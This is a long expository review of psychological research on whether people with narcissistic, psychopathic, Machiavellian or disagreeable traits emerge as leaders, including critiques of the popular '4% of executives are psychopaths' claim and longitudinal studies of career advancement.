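People can notice confidence within an hour, but probably not much else. Paulhus Lab's *Self-Enhancement* briefly describes a longer study from 1998, in which Delroy Paulhus followed groups of five strangers over seven meetings. Self-enhancers, who thought better of themselves than the evidence supported, made a good impression at the first meeting and a bad one by the last. According to Grijalva and colleagues, the other members at first described narcissists as "confident, entertaining, and physically attractive", and weeks later as hostile, arrogant and cold. Macmillan Learning's *Do Narcissists—or "Nice Guys"—Finish Last?* reports that Marius Leckelt and colleagues later found the same pattern.

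Other evidence suggests that the advantage fades without always turning into dislike. The meta-analysis *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* found that people valued self-enhancers more on first acquaintance, but found no such link after long acquaintance. The figure for leadership was also lower among people who had known each other for at least a week (0.09) than among those who had known each other for less time (0.18). However, the lower figure is based on only five samples and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. *The Leader Ship was destined to sink* offers an explanation. Narcissists can emerge as leaders through either dominance or prestige, but their leadership then wanes, probably because they stay dominant and lose others' respect.

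Findings from schoolchildren are hard to explain if narcissists' appeal depends on people not knowing them yet, since classmates usually know each other well. *Narcissism and Leadership in Children* measured narcissism in 332 children aged 7 to 14 and asked them which classmates were leaders. Children with higher narcissism scores tended to get more nominations. Eddie Brummelman, who set up the study with Barbora Nevicka, writes in Scientific American's *Why Narcissists Emerge as Leaders Even in Childhood* that this tendency appeared in 96% of the classrooms, though that figure doesn't measure how strong it was. Years in high office can't have produced the link in children, although popularity in class might make a child more narcissistic.

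The children then did a task in groups of three, with one child chosen at random to lead. Leaders who were more narcissistic thought they had led better, but their groups did no better and the other members did not rate them more highly. But followers with low self-esteem saw narcissistic leaders as more effective, and felt more included under them, than other followers did. Brummelman contrasts this with a 2018 study of adults at work, in which employees with low self-esteem saw narcissistic leaders as abusive and felt burned out.

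### Whether narcissists lead well

Among adults too, narcissists rate their own leadership much higher than other people do. The corrected correlation between narcissism and leadership effectiveness is 0.29 when leaders rate themselves and 0.03 when the measure comes from anyone else. Grijalva and colleagues had expected a negative correlation and wondered whether the relationship was curved, with moderate narcissists leading best.

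They tested this in six samples of employees, 1,713 people in all, whose supervisors had rated their leadership. In every sample the curve bent downwards at the extremes, as they had predicted. The average effect was −0.06, so the curve accounts for less than half of 1% of the differences in ratings, and only two of the samples showed it clearly on their own. The researchers suggest that mild and strong narcissism show up in different behaviour. In three of the samples, agreeing with mild statements that many people accept, such as "I have an interesting mind", tended to go with better leadership. Fewer people agree that "No one ever got ahead by being modest", and agreeing with statements like that tended to go with worse leadership.

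*Narcissistic Leaders–Promise or Peril?* reports a simpler pattern from an experiment in which participants rated leader behaviour typical of low narcissism as the most effective, medium next and high last. Both results suggest that an organization that promoted people purely for leading well would have no reason to seek out extreme narcissists. However, first impressions can mislead an organization about who leads well.

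*Reality at Odds With Perceptions* (Nevicka, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2011) used a task that would make that mistake visible. The researchers formed 50 groups of three students, and a computer randomly picked one member of each to lead and make the final decision. This let them study how narcissists lead separately from how they become leaders. Each group had to hire a secret agent from three candidates. There were 15 facts about each candidate, but each member saw only nine of them. Candidate B looked best to any one member, with six good points and two bad ones, while candidate A had three of each. The full set of facts gave A nine good points and three bad ones, and B six of each, so a group could see that A was better only by pooling what its members knew.

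Followers saw the more narcissistic leaders as having more authority and being more effective. But their groups shared less of the information that only one member held, and were less likely to choose A. The evidence on the final choice is weak, because it comes from only 50 decisions and the result would turn up by chance about 4% of the time if narcissism had no effect. A plausible explanation for the reduced sharing is that self-absorbed leaders ask others too few questions. In Brunell's shipwreck exercise, where everyone had the same facts and no one had formal authority, groups with more narcissistic members did no worse.

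### Dominant leaders in uncertain times

The kind of leader people want also depends on their circumstances. Zhu and Yan (2025) note that people in modern societies generally prefer leaders with prestige to dominant ones, but that dominant leaders gain support in threatening and unpredictable conditions. *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater* (Kakkar and Sivanathan, 2017) tested whether economic uncertainty has this effect, using three studies with more than 140,000 participants across 69 countries.

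In a study during the 2016 US presidential campaign, researchers combined the poverty, unemployment and housing vacancy rates in each participant's zip code into an index of economic uncertainty. The higher the index, the more people preferred Donald Trump to Hillary Clinton, even after the researchers controlled for personal income and population density. In a separate test, participants had rated Trump as more dominant than Clinton. Because the two candidates differed in many other ways, the researchers used an imagined local election for the second study. As they explain in Scientific American, they asked 1,400 people from all 50 states whether they would prefer a dominant leader or one with prestige, and people in areas with more economic uncertainty again tended to prefer the dominant leader. For the third study, they compared the answers that 138,323 people gave to the World Values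 Survey, an international opinion survey, between 2004 and 2016.

These are correlations between places and preferences, and people in struggling areas may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. A dominant leader is also not necessarily power-hungry. If the pattern is causal, though, the correlation between a trait and winning depends on circumstances. Dominant people could have a larger advantage in a crisis than in a calm year, in which case an average over quiet laboratory sessions would understate their advantage when voters are frightened.

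### From one hour to a career

Students in these experiments get course credit whoever leads, and the "leader" is just the person with the highest ratings at the end, so there is no real post to compete for. This could hide some of the effect of wanting power, because people who badly want a post will work for it in ways that a discussion about shipwrecks gives them no reason to try, such as building alliances, flattering a boss or undermining a rival over several years. Brunell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which narcissists performed well when they had a chance of glory and poorly when they did not, and a classroom exercise offers little glory.

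Over a career, unlike in an hour-long meeting, colleagues find out who keeps promises, and a boss can look at years of results. This evidence should make a confident manner count for less, and the lower correlation among people who have known each other longer is consistent with that. But the people who decide on a promotion often barely know the candidate, especially when someone changes employer. Grijalva and colleagues warn against unstructured interviews for this reason. Someone who moves on before disappointing colleagues can make a first impression many times, so each new job would repeat the conditions of the experiment. Experiments based on a single meeting cannot show whether narcissists actually advance this way.

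The exercises also don't test whether anyone is a power maximizer. Participants don't have to give up money, friends or principles to lead, and none of them gains enough power for the researchers to see whether they would stop wanting more. Even the "will to power" item records only what students are willing to say on a questionnaire.

The studies with working adults provide a partial check. Their corrected correlation between narcissism and emergence is 0.12, compared with 0.17 for undergraduates, though it comes from only six samples. Grijalva and colleagues also compared the spread of narcissism scores in the leadership studies with the spread reported in the manuals for one of the tests. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 97% as large among the leaders. Strong selection for narcissism would have removed most of the people with low scores and made the variance much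 smaller. If only the top tenth in a contest became leaders, the variance would fall by about 30% with a correlation of 0.6 between narcissism and winning, but by only about 2% with a correlation of 0.16. The observed figure therefore fits weak selection much better than strong selection, at least for the ordinary managers who make up most such samples. It doesn't directly show whether leaders are more narcissistic on average, because they could all score somewhat higher than other people and still differ from one another just as much.

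## Surveys of who wants power at work and who is promoted

In a laboratory group, everyone is a candidate for leader, even those who don't want to lead. At work, people usually have to apply for a management post, or at least say they want one, and then a boss or a panel has to agree. These two steps can favour different traits. Surveys of students and employees give some idea of who seeks leadership and whom supervisors prefer. Other studies count how many existing managers have dark traits.

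### Who steps forward

Psychologists call willingness to take on leadership roles "motivation to lead" and classify it by reason. Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, asked 750 university students in Singapore about three reasons: enjoying leadership, feeling a duty to lead, and being willing to lead without expecting personal gain. They also asked whether the students planned to lead, using statements such as "I plan to become a general leader or manager in the near future". About two months later, the students filled in personality questionnaires. The table shows how the traits correlated with the answers.

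| Trait | Enjoys leading | Feels a duty to lead | Would lead without personal gain | Plans to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.26 | 0.17 |
| Psychopathy | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Extraversion | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Narcissistic students were more likely to plan on leading. Narcissism had a weight of 0.20 in predicting these plans, even with extraversion and the other Big Five traits, the other dark traits, age and sex held constant. But in the group experiments, extraversion accounted for the whole link between narcissism and being seen as a leader. Groups don't seem to prefer a narcissist to an equally extraverted rival, but the narcissist seems more likely to volunteer.

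The wording of the narcissism and leadership questions overlaps less here than in many studies of narcissism. Kennedy and colleagues used a short questionnaire called the Dirty Dozen, which measures narcissism with statements such as "I tend to want others to admire me". A meta-analysis they cite, by Badura and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.51 between narcissism and enjoying leadership, about twice what Kennedy and colleagues found. Part of that gap may exist because some narcissism questionnaires ask people whether they are born leaders.

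The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how much self-selection could matter. If only the quarter of students with the firmest plans to lead applied for management posts, the applicants would average 0.27 × 1.27, or about 0.34, standard deviations above the student average in narcissism. That is more than the 0.20 that a round of promotion added in the earlier example, and it would occur before employers chose anyone. For psychopathy, the shift would be about zero. However, some students who plan to lead will never apply for a management post.

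The column on personal gain helps show whether such people are maximizers, who put power above everything else. A maximizer should accept a leadership post even if it brought no perks and took up their free time, but students with higher scores on any of the dark traits were less willing to lead on those terms. They seem to want leadership partly for its perks, which fits ordinary self-interest better than a single overriding goal. Students who were willing to lead without personal gain were no more likely than others to plan on leading, so an employer who wants selfless managers may have to ask them to lead.

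*Dark Triad Work Preferences* (Du et al., 2026), published in *Personality and Individual Differences*, reports a survey of 609 undergraduates, who answered questions about seven narrower dark traits and, two weeks later, about their interest in eight areas of work. The researchers then built a network that links the traits and interests by partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things are associated when everything else in the network is held constant. Influence, the area that covers leading and persuading people in business, politics and law, had the strongest connections overall and was the main bridge between the dark traits and the career interests. These rankings are relative to the rest of the network, so the connections themselves could still be weak.

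Holistic News's *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident* reports the results for individual traits, not all of which went with an interest in power. Narcissistic students at this American university leaned towards both influence and creative work. Students with a cynical view of human nature, one half of Machiavellianism, were more interested in leadership, but those high in manipulative tactics, the other half, preferred creative work and jobs involving nature. Meanness, the callous part of psychopathy, went with an interest in technology and mechanical work. *Niche-specialization at work* had earlier found similarly varied preferences in samples of 424 and 274 people. Narcissists liked enterprising careers, among others, people high in psychopathy preferred practical ones, and Machiavellians mainly wanted to avoid caring for others.

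Circumstances may also change who volunteers to lead. In *To Lead, or to Follow?*, Guillén, Jacquart and Hogg (2023) studied self-uncertainty, or doubt about oneself and one's place in the world. They theorized that self-uncertain people look for a group to identify with and a leader to follow, and so become less keen to lead. In four studies of 400 to 2,641 participants, self-uncertainty reduced motivation to lead, but only among people low in dark traits. People high in dark traits were more motivated to lead to begin with and remained so.

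This could raise the share of candidates with dark traits without making any individual more ambitious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the population is high in dark traits. If half of them volunteer to lead, and a fifth of everyone else does, people high in dark traits make up 22% of the volunteers. If a crisis then halves the number of other volunteers, their share rises to 36%. Voters in economically uncertain places also seem to prefer dominant leaders, so a crisis could increase both the share of such candidates and their appeal to voters.

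An earlier conference version, *Leadership and the dark triad* (Guillén Ramo, Jacquart and Hogg, 2018), reported three smaller experiments in which uncertainty made people with dark traits more hostile, and the hostility increased their motivation to lead. The journal article reports only that their motivation stayed the same. *The 'dark triad' and populism's perfect storm*, an article from Guillén's business school, Esade, warns that such leaders might create chaos on purpose to gain power. That is speculation, since the four studies measured people's motivation and not what leaders do with a crisis.

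### Whom supervisors favour

Nevicka and Sedikides (2021) found that supervisors saw narcissistic employees as more promotable, even though supervisors know their staff much better than strangers in an experiment know each other and should have had time to tire of narcissists. *Narcissists are more likely to gain power at work* (Ellwood, 2021) describes their three studies. In the first, 93 supervisors in the Netherlands rated how suitable their employees were for promotion. Employees with higher narcissism scores got higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for sex and length of service.

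In the second study, with 85 supervisors, Nevicka and Sedikides looked for the reason. Narcissistic employees' sense of power, such as feeling in charge of their team's decisions, explained their higher ratings. They also told their bosses about their achievements more often, but this did not explain the ratings. Nevicka and Sedikides think that these employees act as if they already had a higher post, and that supervisors notice. Alternatively, a boss who already trusts an employee with decisions may make that employee feel powerful and also rate them as promotable.

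An experiment addressed part of this problem by having 181 British supervisors read about a narcissistic candidate for promotion whose questionnaire answers suggested either high or low power. The supervisors preferred the high-power version, so acting powerful can improve a candidate's chances. But every supervisor read about a narcissist, so the experiment can't show whether a modest candidate who seemed equally powerful would have done worse. None of the three studies recorded whether anyone got promoted.

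Supervisors in these studies may have missed the unpleasant side of narcissism. Mercadante and colleagues (2026) asked whether some managers recognise dark traits and want them anyway. In two main and two supplementary studies, with 1,209 participants in total, managers judged job candidates who varied in dark traits and rated the traits of their favourite and least favourite subordinates. Managers who cared more about their own advancement and power judged subordinates with dark traits more favourably because they expected those subordinates to help them achieve these goals. Dominance-oriented managers, who lead by intimidation, cared more about these goals, so they also judged such subordinates more favourably.

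That makes subordinates with dark traits sound more popular than they are. Karl Aquino, one of the researchers, told HR Reporter in *The ‘dark’ side of hiring* that leaders generally prefer employees without those traits. The statistical model predicts the opposite preference only for managers whose agentic goals are more than three standard deviations above average, particularly when the job involves harming other employees. If these goals follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 is that extreme, so a sample of 1,209 should contain one or two. The predicted reversal is therefore mostly extrapolated from the answers of less extreme managers.

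Whether people prefer an employee with a dark personality may depend more on the task than on the manager. In one supplementary study, participants read about a leader who wanted to fire every employee who refused a COVID-19 vaccine, but without looking bad. Participants in general, not just the ruthless ones, preferred such an employee for the task.

If dominance-oriented managers collect near the top and choose their own successors, dark traits could become more useful with each promotion, which would add to the shift calculated for eight rounds. But a subordinate whom the boss keeps for firing people also takes the blame for the firings. Mercadante and colleagues measured how much managers liked such people, not whether they promoted them.

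### Where the 4% figure comes from

The claim that 4% of executives are psychopaths goes back to *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies, assessed 203 people the companies had picked for management training. He used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, on which a rater scores someone from 0 to 40 after an interview and a look at their records. Researchers commonly treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy, and eight of the 203 people (3.9%) reached it.

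The statistic rests on only eight people, so even if the 203 participants had been a random sample of managers, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 2% and 8%. The sample wasn't random, because the companies chose who took part. Only 21 participants were chief executives or presidents of a company or division, and 45 managed nobody. Among the nine people who scored 25 or more, the paper lists two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors and one other manager, but mentions no chief executive.

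Psychopathy did not increase with rank either; the correlation was 0.02. Four of the nine high scorers (44%) were directors or vice-presidents, while 56% of the whole sample held the rank of director or above. The companies were also no more likely to mark people with higher scores as having high potential. These results suggest that psychopathy did not help people get promoted, but everyone in the sample had already impressed their employer, which could hide a link.

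Most managers scored very low. The average was 3.6 out of 40, and 80% scored 3 or less. Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to a shorter 24-point scale to compare them with a large community sample. The managers' average was slightly lower than the community's (2.2 against 2.7). But a larger share of the managers scored at least 13, which some researchers treat as possible psychopathy (5.9% against 1.2%).

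Selecting for a trait that follows a bell curve would raise both the average and the share of extreme scores, so something else must have happened. Perhaps companies screen out mildly irresponsible people but miss a few who are also charming. The difference could also come from the measurement, since Babiak scored all the managers himself and other raters scored the community sample.

Managers with higher psychopathy scores tended to make a better impression but perform worse. Colleagues rated them higher on communication (a correlation of 0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30) but much lower on teamwork (−0.71), and their bosses gave them worse appraisals (−0.41). Some companies still saw leadership potential in people with poor reviews, which Babiak and colleagues attributed to their skill at manipulating decision makers. But two high scorers were put on probation during the study, and both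 took legal action against their employers. The negative correlations may be somewhat inflated, because Babiak had interviewed the same bosses and subordinates before scoring anyone and probably heard the same complaints that went into the ratings.

Esade has since reported the figure from Babiak's study as 4% of leaders against 1% of the population. It dates the research to 2007 and applies the numbers to the whole Dark Triad, although Babiak assessed only psychopathy.

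Larger figures of 12% and 20% also circulate. Iowa State University quotes a headline claiming that "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath". Babiak's data support neither figure. Even the looser threshold of 13 gives less than 6%, and reaching 20% would require counting everyone who scored above 3 out of 40.

### Ninety-two samples on psychopathy and leadership

Headlines about psychopathic leaders led Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) to write *Shall we serve the dark lords?*, a meta-analysis of 92 samples. Psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with emerging as a leader and a weak negative correlation with leading effectively. They had a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire their followers and help them develop. The researchers concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown. In a university account of the study,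 Credé says there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective. Among women, these tendencies made almost no difference to who became a leader and were associated with lower effectiveness ratings. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms call this a double standard in which men are rewarded for behaviour that women are punished for. If so, selection for these traits differs by gender, and a single correlation for everyone understates the advantage for men.

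The researchers also found small curved relationships, and suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be best for effectiveness. They reason that leaders need some boldness to act in uncertain times, but that recklessness and nastiness put people off. According to Medical News Today, the researchers acknowledge that they had relatively few studies, that there is no standard measure of psychopathy, and that most studies relied on people's opinions of a leader rather than on results.

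The result may also depend on how a study defines becoming a leader. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the meta-analysis found a positive link between psychopathy and rank, speed of promotion and number of leadership posts held. The link with other people's ratings of leadership potential was slightly negative and not statistically significant. The pattern for narcissism is roughly the reverse, with the best evidence coming from such ratings. People high in psychopathy may get posts without looking like leaders to their peers. Or they may change jobs more often, which would increase the number of posts they have held without taking them any higher.

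*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* surveyed 3,387 people and found that total psychopathy scores correlated 0.13 with the number of leadership positions a person had held. Among the components of psychopathy, the correlation was 0.15 for fearless dominance (boldness), 0.09 for self-centred impulsivity and 0.05 for coldheartedness. As with narcissism and extraversion, the socially confident part of the trait seems to account for most of the link with leadership, and callousness for little of it.

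A correlation of 0.13 also makes the larger headline figures hard to believe. If psychopathy follows a bell curve and 1.2% of people score 13 or more, as in the community sample, a contest won by 1 person in 1,000 would raise that share to about 3% among the winners. Reaching 12% would take a selection intensity of about 8, and reaching 20% would take about 11. Even a contest won by 1 person in 65,536 has an intensity of only 4.4. Repeated rounds of promotion don't make these figures more plausible, because a count of all the posts someone has held already reflects their whole career so far. The correlation could be stronger at the very top than in a general survey, but it would have to be several times stronger to produce these figures.

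### Why a difference between levels is hard to explain

Babiak found no link between psychopathy and rank, but Diller and colleagues (2021) found that Dark Triad scores rose with leadership level. Tomilovskiy and Konovalova (2026), in *The Dark Triad in Managers*, also found the highest scores at the top, but in only 30 managers. The findings don't directly conflict, because Diller and colleagues looked at all three traits, and narcissism could rise with level while psychopathy stays flat.

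Even if directors really do score higher than team leaders, a survey that questions each person once cannot show how much of the gap arose because high scorers sought promotion more, because they were chosen more often, or because holding power raised their scores. It also misses people who reached the same level and then left, and they may have been more modest than those who stayed.

*When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a 2026 review, found that most studies of dark traits at work were one-off surveys of people describing themselves, and that very few used experiments or followed people over time. The student surveys mostly rule out the effects of holding power, since few students have had much, but they record only what students intend to do, not the careers they go on to have.

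Machiavellianism is the least studied of the three traits in this respect. Kennedy and colleagues knew of no earlier research relating it to any of the three reasons for wanting to lead, so they made no prediction about Machiavellian students' plans. They found a correlation of 0.17, but the weight was only 0.04 when they held the other traits constant. *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad* cites some research in which managers scored higher on Machiavellianism than other employees, but this again doesn't show whether they scored higher before they became managers.

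This gap is a problem because the argument about leadership concerns a patient, calculating power-seeker, who resembles a Machiavellian more than a narcissist who wants applause or an impulsive psychopath. Such a person is also the hardest to identify with a questionnaire. One Dirty Dozen item is "I have used deceit or lied to get my way", and a skilled manipulator who hopes for promotion has good reason to disagree with it.

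## Careers followed over time, and whether power changes people

If researchers measure personality in students or conscripts who have never had a job, then find out ten or more years later who has power, any link must come from traits people already had or from something else already in place, such as a wealthy family. Being the boss can't have changed their personalities before they were measured. But career studies combine the effects of everything that happened in between, so they can't show whether ambitious people applied for more posts or won more of the ones they applied for.

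### Students and the power they had 14 years later

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, followed two groups of American students into their careers. They published their analysis plans for both studies in advance (preregistration), so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking answer.

The 457 people in the first study had filled in a Big Five questionnaire as undergraduates or MBA students between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, they reported how much influence they had over decisions, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they stood in their organization. The second study followed another 214 people, and 540 of their coworkers also rated them. The coworkers' ratings of participants' power largely matched the participants' own, and leaving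 out the self-ratings didn't change the results.

| Trait measured in school | Weight in predicting power, study 1 | Weight in predicting power, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Disagreeableness | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

A weight of 0.25 means that people one standard deviation higher on the trait had, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation more power, with the other trait held constant. The brackets give the 95% confidence intervals.

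Pooling the two studies gives disagreeableness a weight of about 0.04, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.11. Under the selection formula, the most powerful 1 in 1,000 people would be only about 0.12 standard deviations more disagreeable than average, or about 0.4 at the top of that range. They would be about 0.8 standard deviations more extraverted than average.

Anderson and colleagues looked for exceptions and found no reliable ones. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very disagreeable or very agreeable ones. Men gained no more from being disagreeable than women did. Frequently changing employers didn't help disagreeable people either, which counts against the idea that they get ahead by leaving before their colleagues learn what they are like.

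The studies found no clear sign that disagreeable people thrived in workplaces that participants described as harsh, suspicious and selfish, though the estimates allow for a small advantage. In the first study, the estimated weight of disagreeableness was about 0.12 in a workplace one standard deviation more combative than average. The difference from ordinary workplaces could be due to chance, and it was smaller in the second study.

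### Why aggression did not pay overall

In the second study, participants and their coworkers also rated how the participants behaved at work. The table shows how four kinds of behaviour correlated with power and with the traits participants had reported 14 years earlier.

| Behaviour | Power | Extraversion | Disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
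| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

Extraverts did more of every behaviour associated with power. Disagreeable people intimidated others more but were less generous. Anderson and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits the link between a trait and an outcome into the part that runs through each behaviour. The link between disagreeableness and power was about 0.11 through aggression and about -0.16 through lack of generosity, so the two roughly cancelled out.

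This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. People who already have power can intimidate others with less risk to themselves and have more favours to give, so each link may partly reflect the effect of power on behaviour.

If disagreeable people lose what they gain from aggression because they also tend to be ungenerous, that is more reassuring about them than about calculating people. Someone who wanted power above all else could intimidate people or help them, depending on which was more useful. They would also cultivate influential people, the behavior most strongly linked with power, which disagreeable people did no more than anyone else. A study of disagreeableness would largely miss such a person.

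### How much the null result rules out

About a third (32.5%) of the people whom Anderson and colleagues reached by email for the first study completed the survey. Those who answered had much the same personalities in school as those who didn't, which makes a biased sample less likely but doesn't rule it out. Disagreeable people who had become very powerful might have been too busy or uninterested to help their old university, while disagreeable people in ordinary jobs replied at the usual rate. The respondents could then closely match the original students in personality, and the study would still miss a real advantage that disagreeable people had in gaining power.

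The participants were also about 38 years old on average, and few can have reached the very top. A random sample of 671 people would include, on average, fewer than one from the top 1 in 1,000. Even if these graduates were ten times as likely to get that far, only about seven would have done so. The results therefore describe how people rise through the middle of organizations, and a trait that matters only in the last promotion or two would hardly show up.

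The most serious limit is that disagreeableness is a broader trait than appetite for power, and a person can have either without the other. Anderson and colleagues tested the narrower components of disagreeableness and found that none was linked to power, so the broad score doesn't obscure an advantage for, say, manipulative people. But as in the group experiments, extraversion may cover part of the desire to take charge, so its weight of 0.25 could partly reflect selection for appetite for power, though the two studies don't show how much.

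As Anderson and colleagues point out, organizations gave power to disagreeable people at the same rate as to agreeable ones, although one might hope that they would keep disagreeable people out of power. The null result therefore doesn't show that organizations guard against disagreeable leaders.

### Swedish conscripts who became chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the military records of 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978. Military service was compulsory for these cohorts and the army tested nearly every man, so low response rates were not a problem. At 18, each man took an intelligence test and had an interview with a psychologist. About 26,000 of the men were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010.

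The psychologists gave higher scores to men who were outgoing, independent, persistent and emotionally stable, and who showed initiative and a willingness to take responsibility. A strong desire to serve in the military did not raise the score. Adams and colleagues call this score "noncognitive ability", and it resembles a mix of extraversion and emotional stability.

This score predicted who became a chief executive better than intelligence or height did. The median chief executive of a large company (at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher in the interview than 92% of all the men, compared with 83% for intelligence and 74% for height. Chief executives of small companies averaged about half a standard deviation above other men in the interview score, and chief executives of large companies averaged about two thirds of a standard deviation above those of small companies.

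These figures allow a rough check on the earlier arithmetic about promotion. Around 150 of the men, or about 1 in 9,000, ran large companies, and their average interview score was about 1.2 standard deviations above the population's. If a single contest had selected them, the correlation between score and winning would have to be about 0.3 to produce that gap. If they had instead come through six or seven rounds that each kept the top quarter, with luck independent in each round, a correlation of about 0.15 would be enough. This is close to the 0.16 in the earlier examples, but that figure was for a different trait, so the match may be a coincidence. The interview scores do show that a shift of more than one standard deviation can happen in real careers.

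The interview score may not have caused all of this shift. Men who did well in the interview may have been more intelligent or come from better-connected families, and both help a career. Adams and colleagues found that family-firm chief executives who belonged to the founding family scored lower on all the traits than chief executives of other companies. These firms may choose from a small pool of relatives, or family members may have other advantages, such as early experience of business.

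High scores were far from enough to make a man chief executive of a large company. For every large-company chief executive, more than 100 other men in management jobs had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive but never ran a large company in those seven years.

The Swedish evidence shows strong selection for socially confident, stable people. It doesn't show whether those who reached the top were more power-hungry than other confident men, because the psychologists weren't scoring callousness or a desire to dominate. A later test of applicants to the Swedish military academy, which Adams and colleagues cite, did measure agreeableness. Successful applicants were more extraverted and emotionally stable than a comparison group but about equally agreeable, much like the Americans who gained power in Anderson's studies.

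### Narcissists who reached the top sooner

One study seems to show the opposite. *The perks of narcissism* (Rovelli and Curnis, 2020) found that among 172 Italian chief executives, the highly narcissistic ones had reached the position sooner, in both family and non-family firms.

But all 172 had become chief executive, so the study can't show whether narcissists are more likely to get the job. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 narcissistic managers and 1,000 modest ones, ten of the narcissists might become chief executive after 15 years, while the rest make enemies, lose a large bet or get fired. Twenty of the modest managers might become chief executive after 20 years. A survey of those 30 chief executives would show that the narcissists rose five years faster, even though narcissists were half as likely to get the job.

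The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. People who take big risks early should tend either to rise fast or to drop out, like the gambler in the promotion tournament described earlier. A survey of chief executives includes only those who rose.

Rising faster is still some evidence of an advantage. If narcissists failed no more often than other managers, their faster rise would give them more years to reach the top, and more of them would get there before retirement. To find out whether they fail more often, researchers would need to measure narcissism in everyone who joined a set of companies and follow them all, including those who left or stalled.

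### The same graduates measured twice

Wille, De Fruyt and De Clercq (2013), in *Expanding and reconceptualizing aberrant personality at work*, came closer to this design. They had personality scores for 247 Belgians, measured in 1994, three months before they graduated, and again in 2009, when they also reported their position at work. The researchers used detailed answers to a Big Five questionnaire to calculate how closely each person resembled the clinical descriptions of several personality disorders, without diagnosing anyone. The antisocial score measures something close to psychopathy.

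Researchers concluded that people with antisocial and narcissistic tendencies generally rose higher. But the strength of the link depends heavily on when they measured personality.

| Trait | Correlation with management level, trait measured in 2009 | Correlation with management level, trait measured in 1994 | 1994 correlation expected from ordinary drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial tendencies | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
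| Narcissistic tendencies | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Extraversion | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Disagreeableness | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The dark traits were about twice as strongly linked to rank when the researchers measured both in the same year as when they used trait scores from 15 years earlier. Everyone's personality drifts over 15 years, so an old score should predict rank less well than a new one even if promotion changes nobody. We therefore can't conclude from this difference that promotion made people darker.

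The last column shows an estimate of how much weaker the link should be for that reason alone. For narcissistic tendencies, the scores from 1994 and 2009 correlated 0.61. If rank depends only on what people are like now, the 1994 scores should correlate with it at 0.61 × 0.29, or about 0.18. Drift explains almost all of the difference for extraversion and disagreeableness. For the two dark traits, the actual figures are slightly lower than drift predicts, which would fit with a high post having increased those traits a little. But with only about 240 people, gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

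The 1994 scores give only weak support to the idea that dark traits help people rise. Holding gender constant reduced the correlations to 0.13 for antisocial tendencies and 0.10 for narcissistic ones, and neither passed Wille and colleagues' strict significance test. Both scores also include assertiveness and excitement-seeking, which are parts of extraversion. Adding all six of the students' disorder-based scores from 1994 to their Big Five scores explained only about 1% more of the differences in management level.

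Boasting may also explain part of the stronger link in 2009. With gender held constant, narcissistic tendencies that year correlated 0.24 with the management level people claimed, but only 0.13 with their number of subordinates and 0.12 with their income, which are harder to exaggerate.

### Giving people power at random

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) tested whether power corrupts by assigning it at random. Students at a Swiss business school played games for real money, and those chosen as leaders decided how much they and their followers would get.

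Each of the 162 leaders in the first experiment had either one follower or three and made one decision. They could leave the default split unchanged, give up a little so that their followers got more, or take 50 extra points and reduce their followers' total by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points and reduce their followers' total by 180.

| Leader's power | Predicted share who took extra money at the group's expense |
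|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

More power doubled the share of leaders who behaved badly. Roles were assigned at random, so this can't be because greedier people got the more powerful roles.

In the second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked all participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the option that enriched the leader at the group's expense. The researchers told them this result, then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. All the leaders began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them gained two more followers, and in the third they also gained the more lucrative option. The other 96 continued as before.

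Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 81% of those with high power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those with low power. So power made people much more likely to break a rule they had just endorsed, but more than half of the low-power leaders broke it too.

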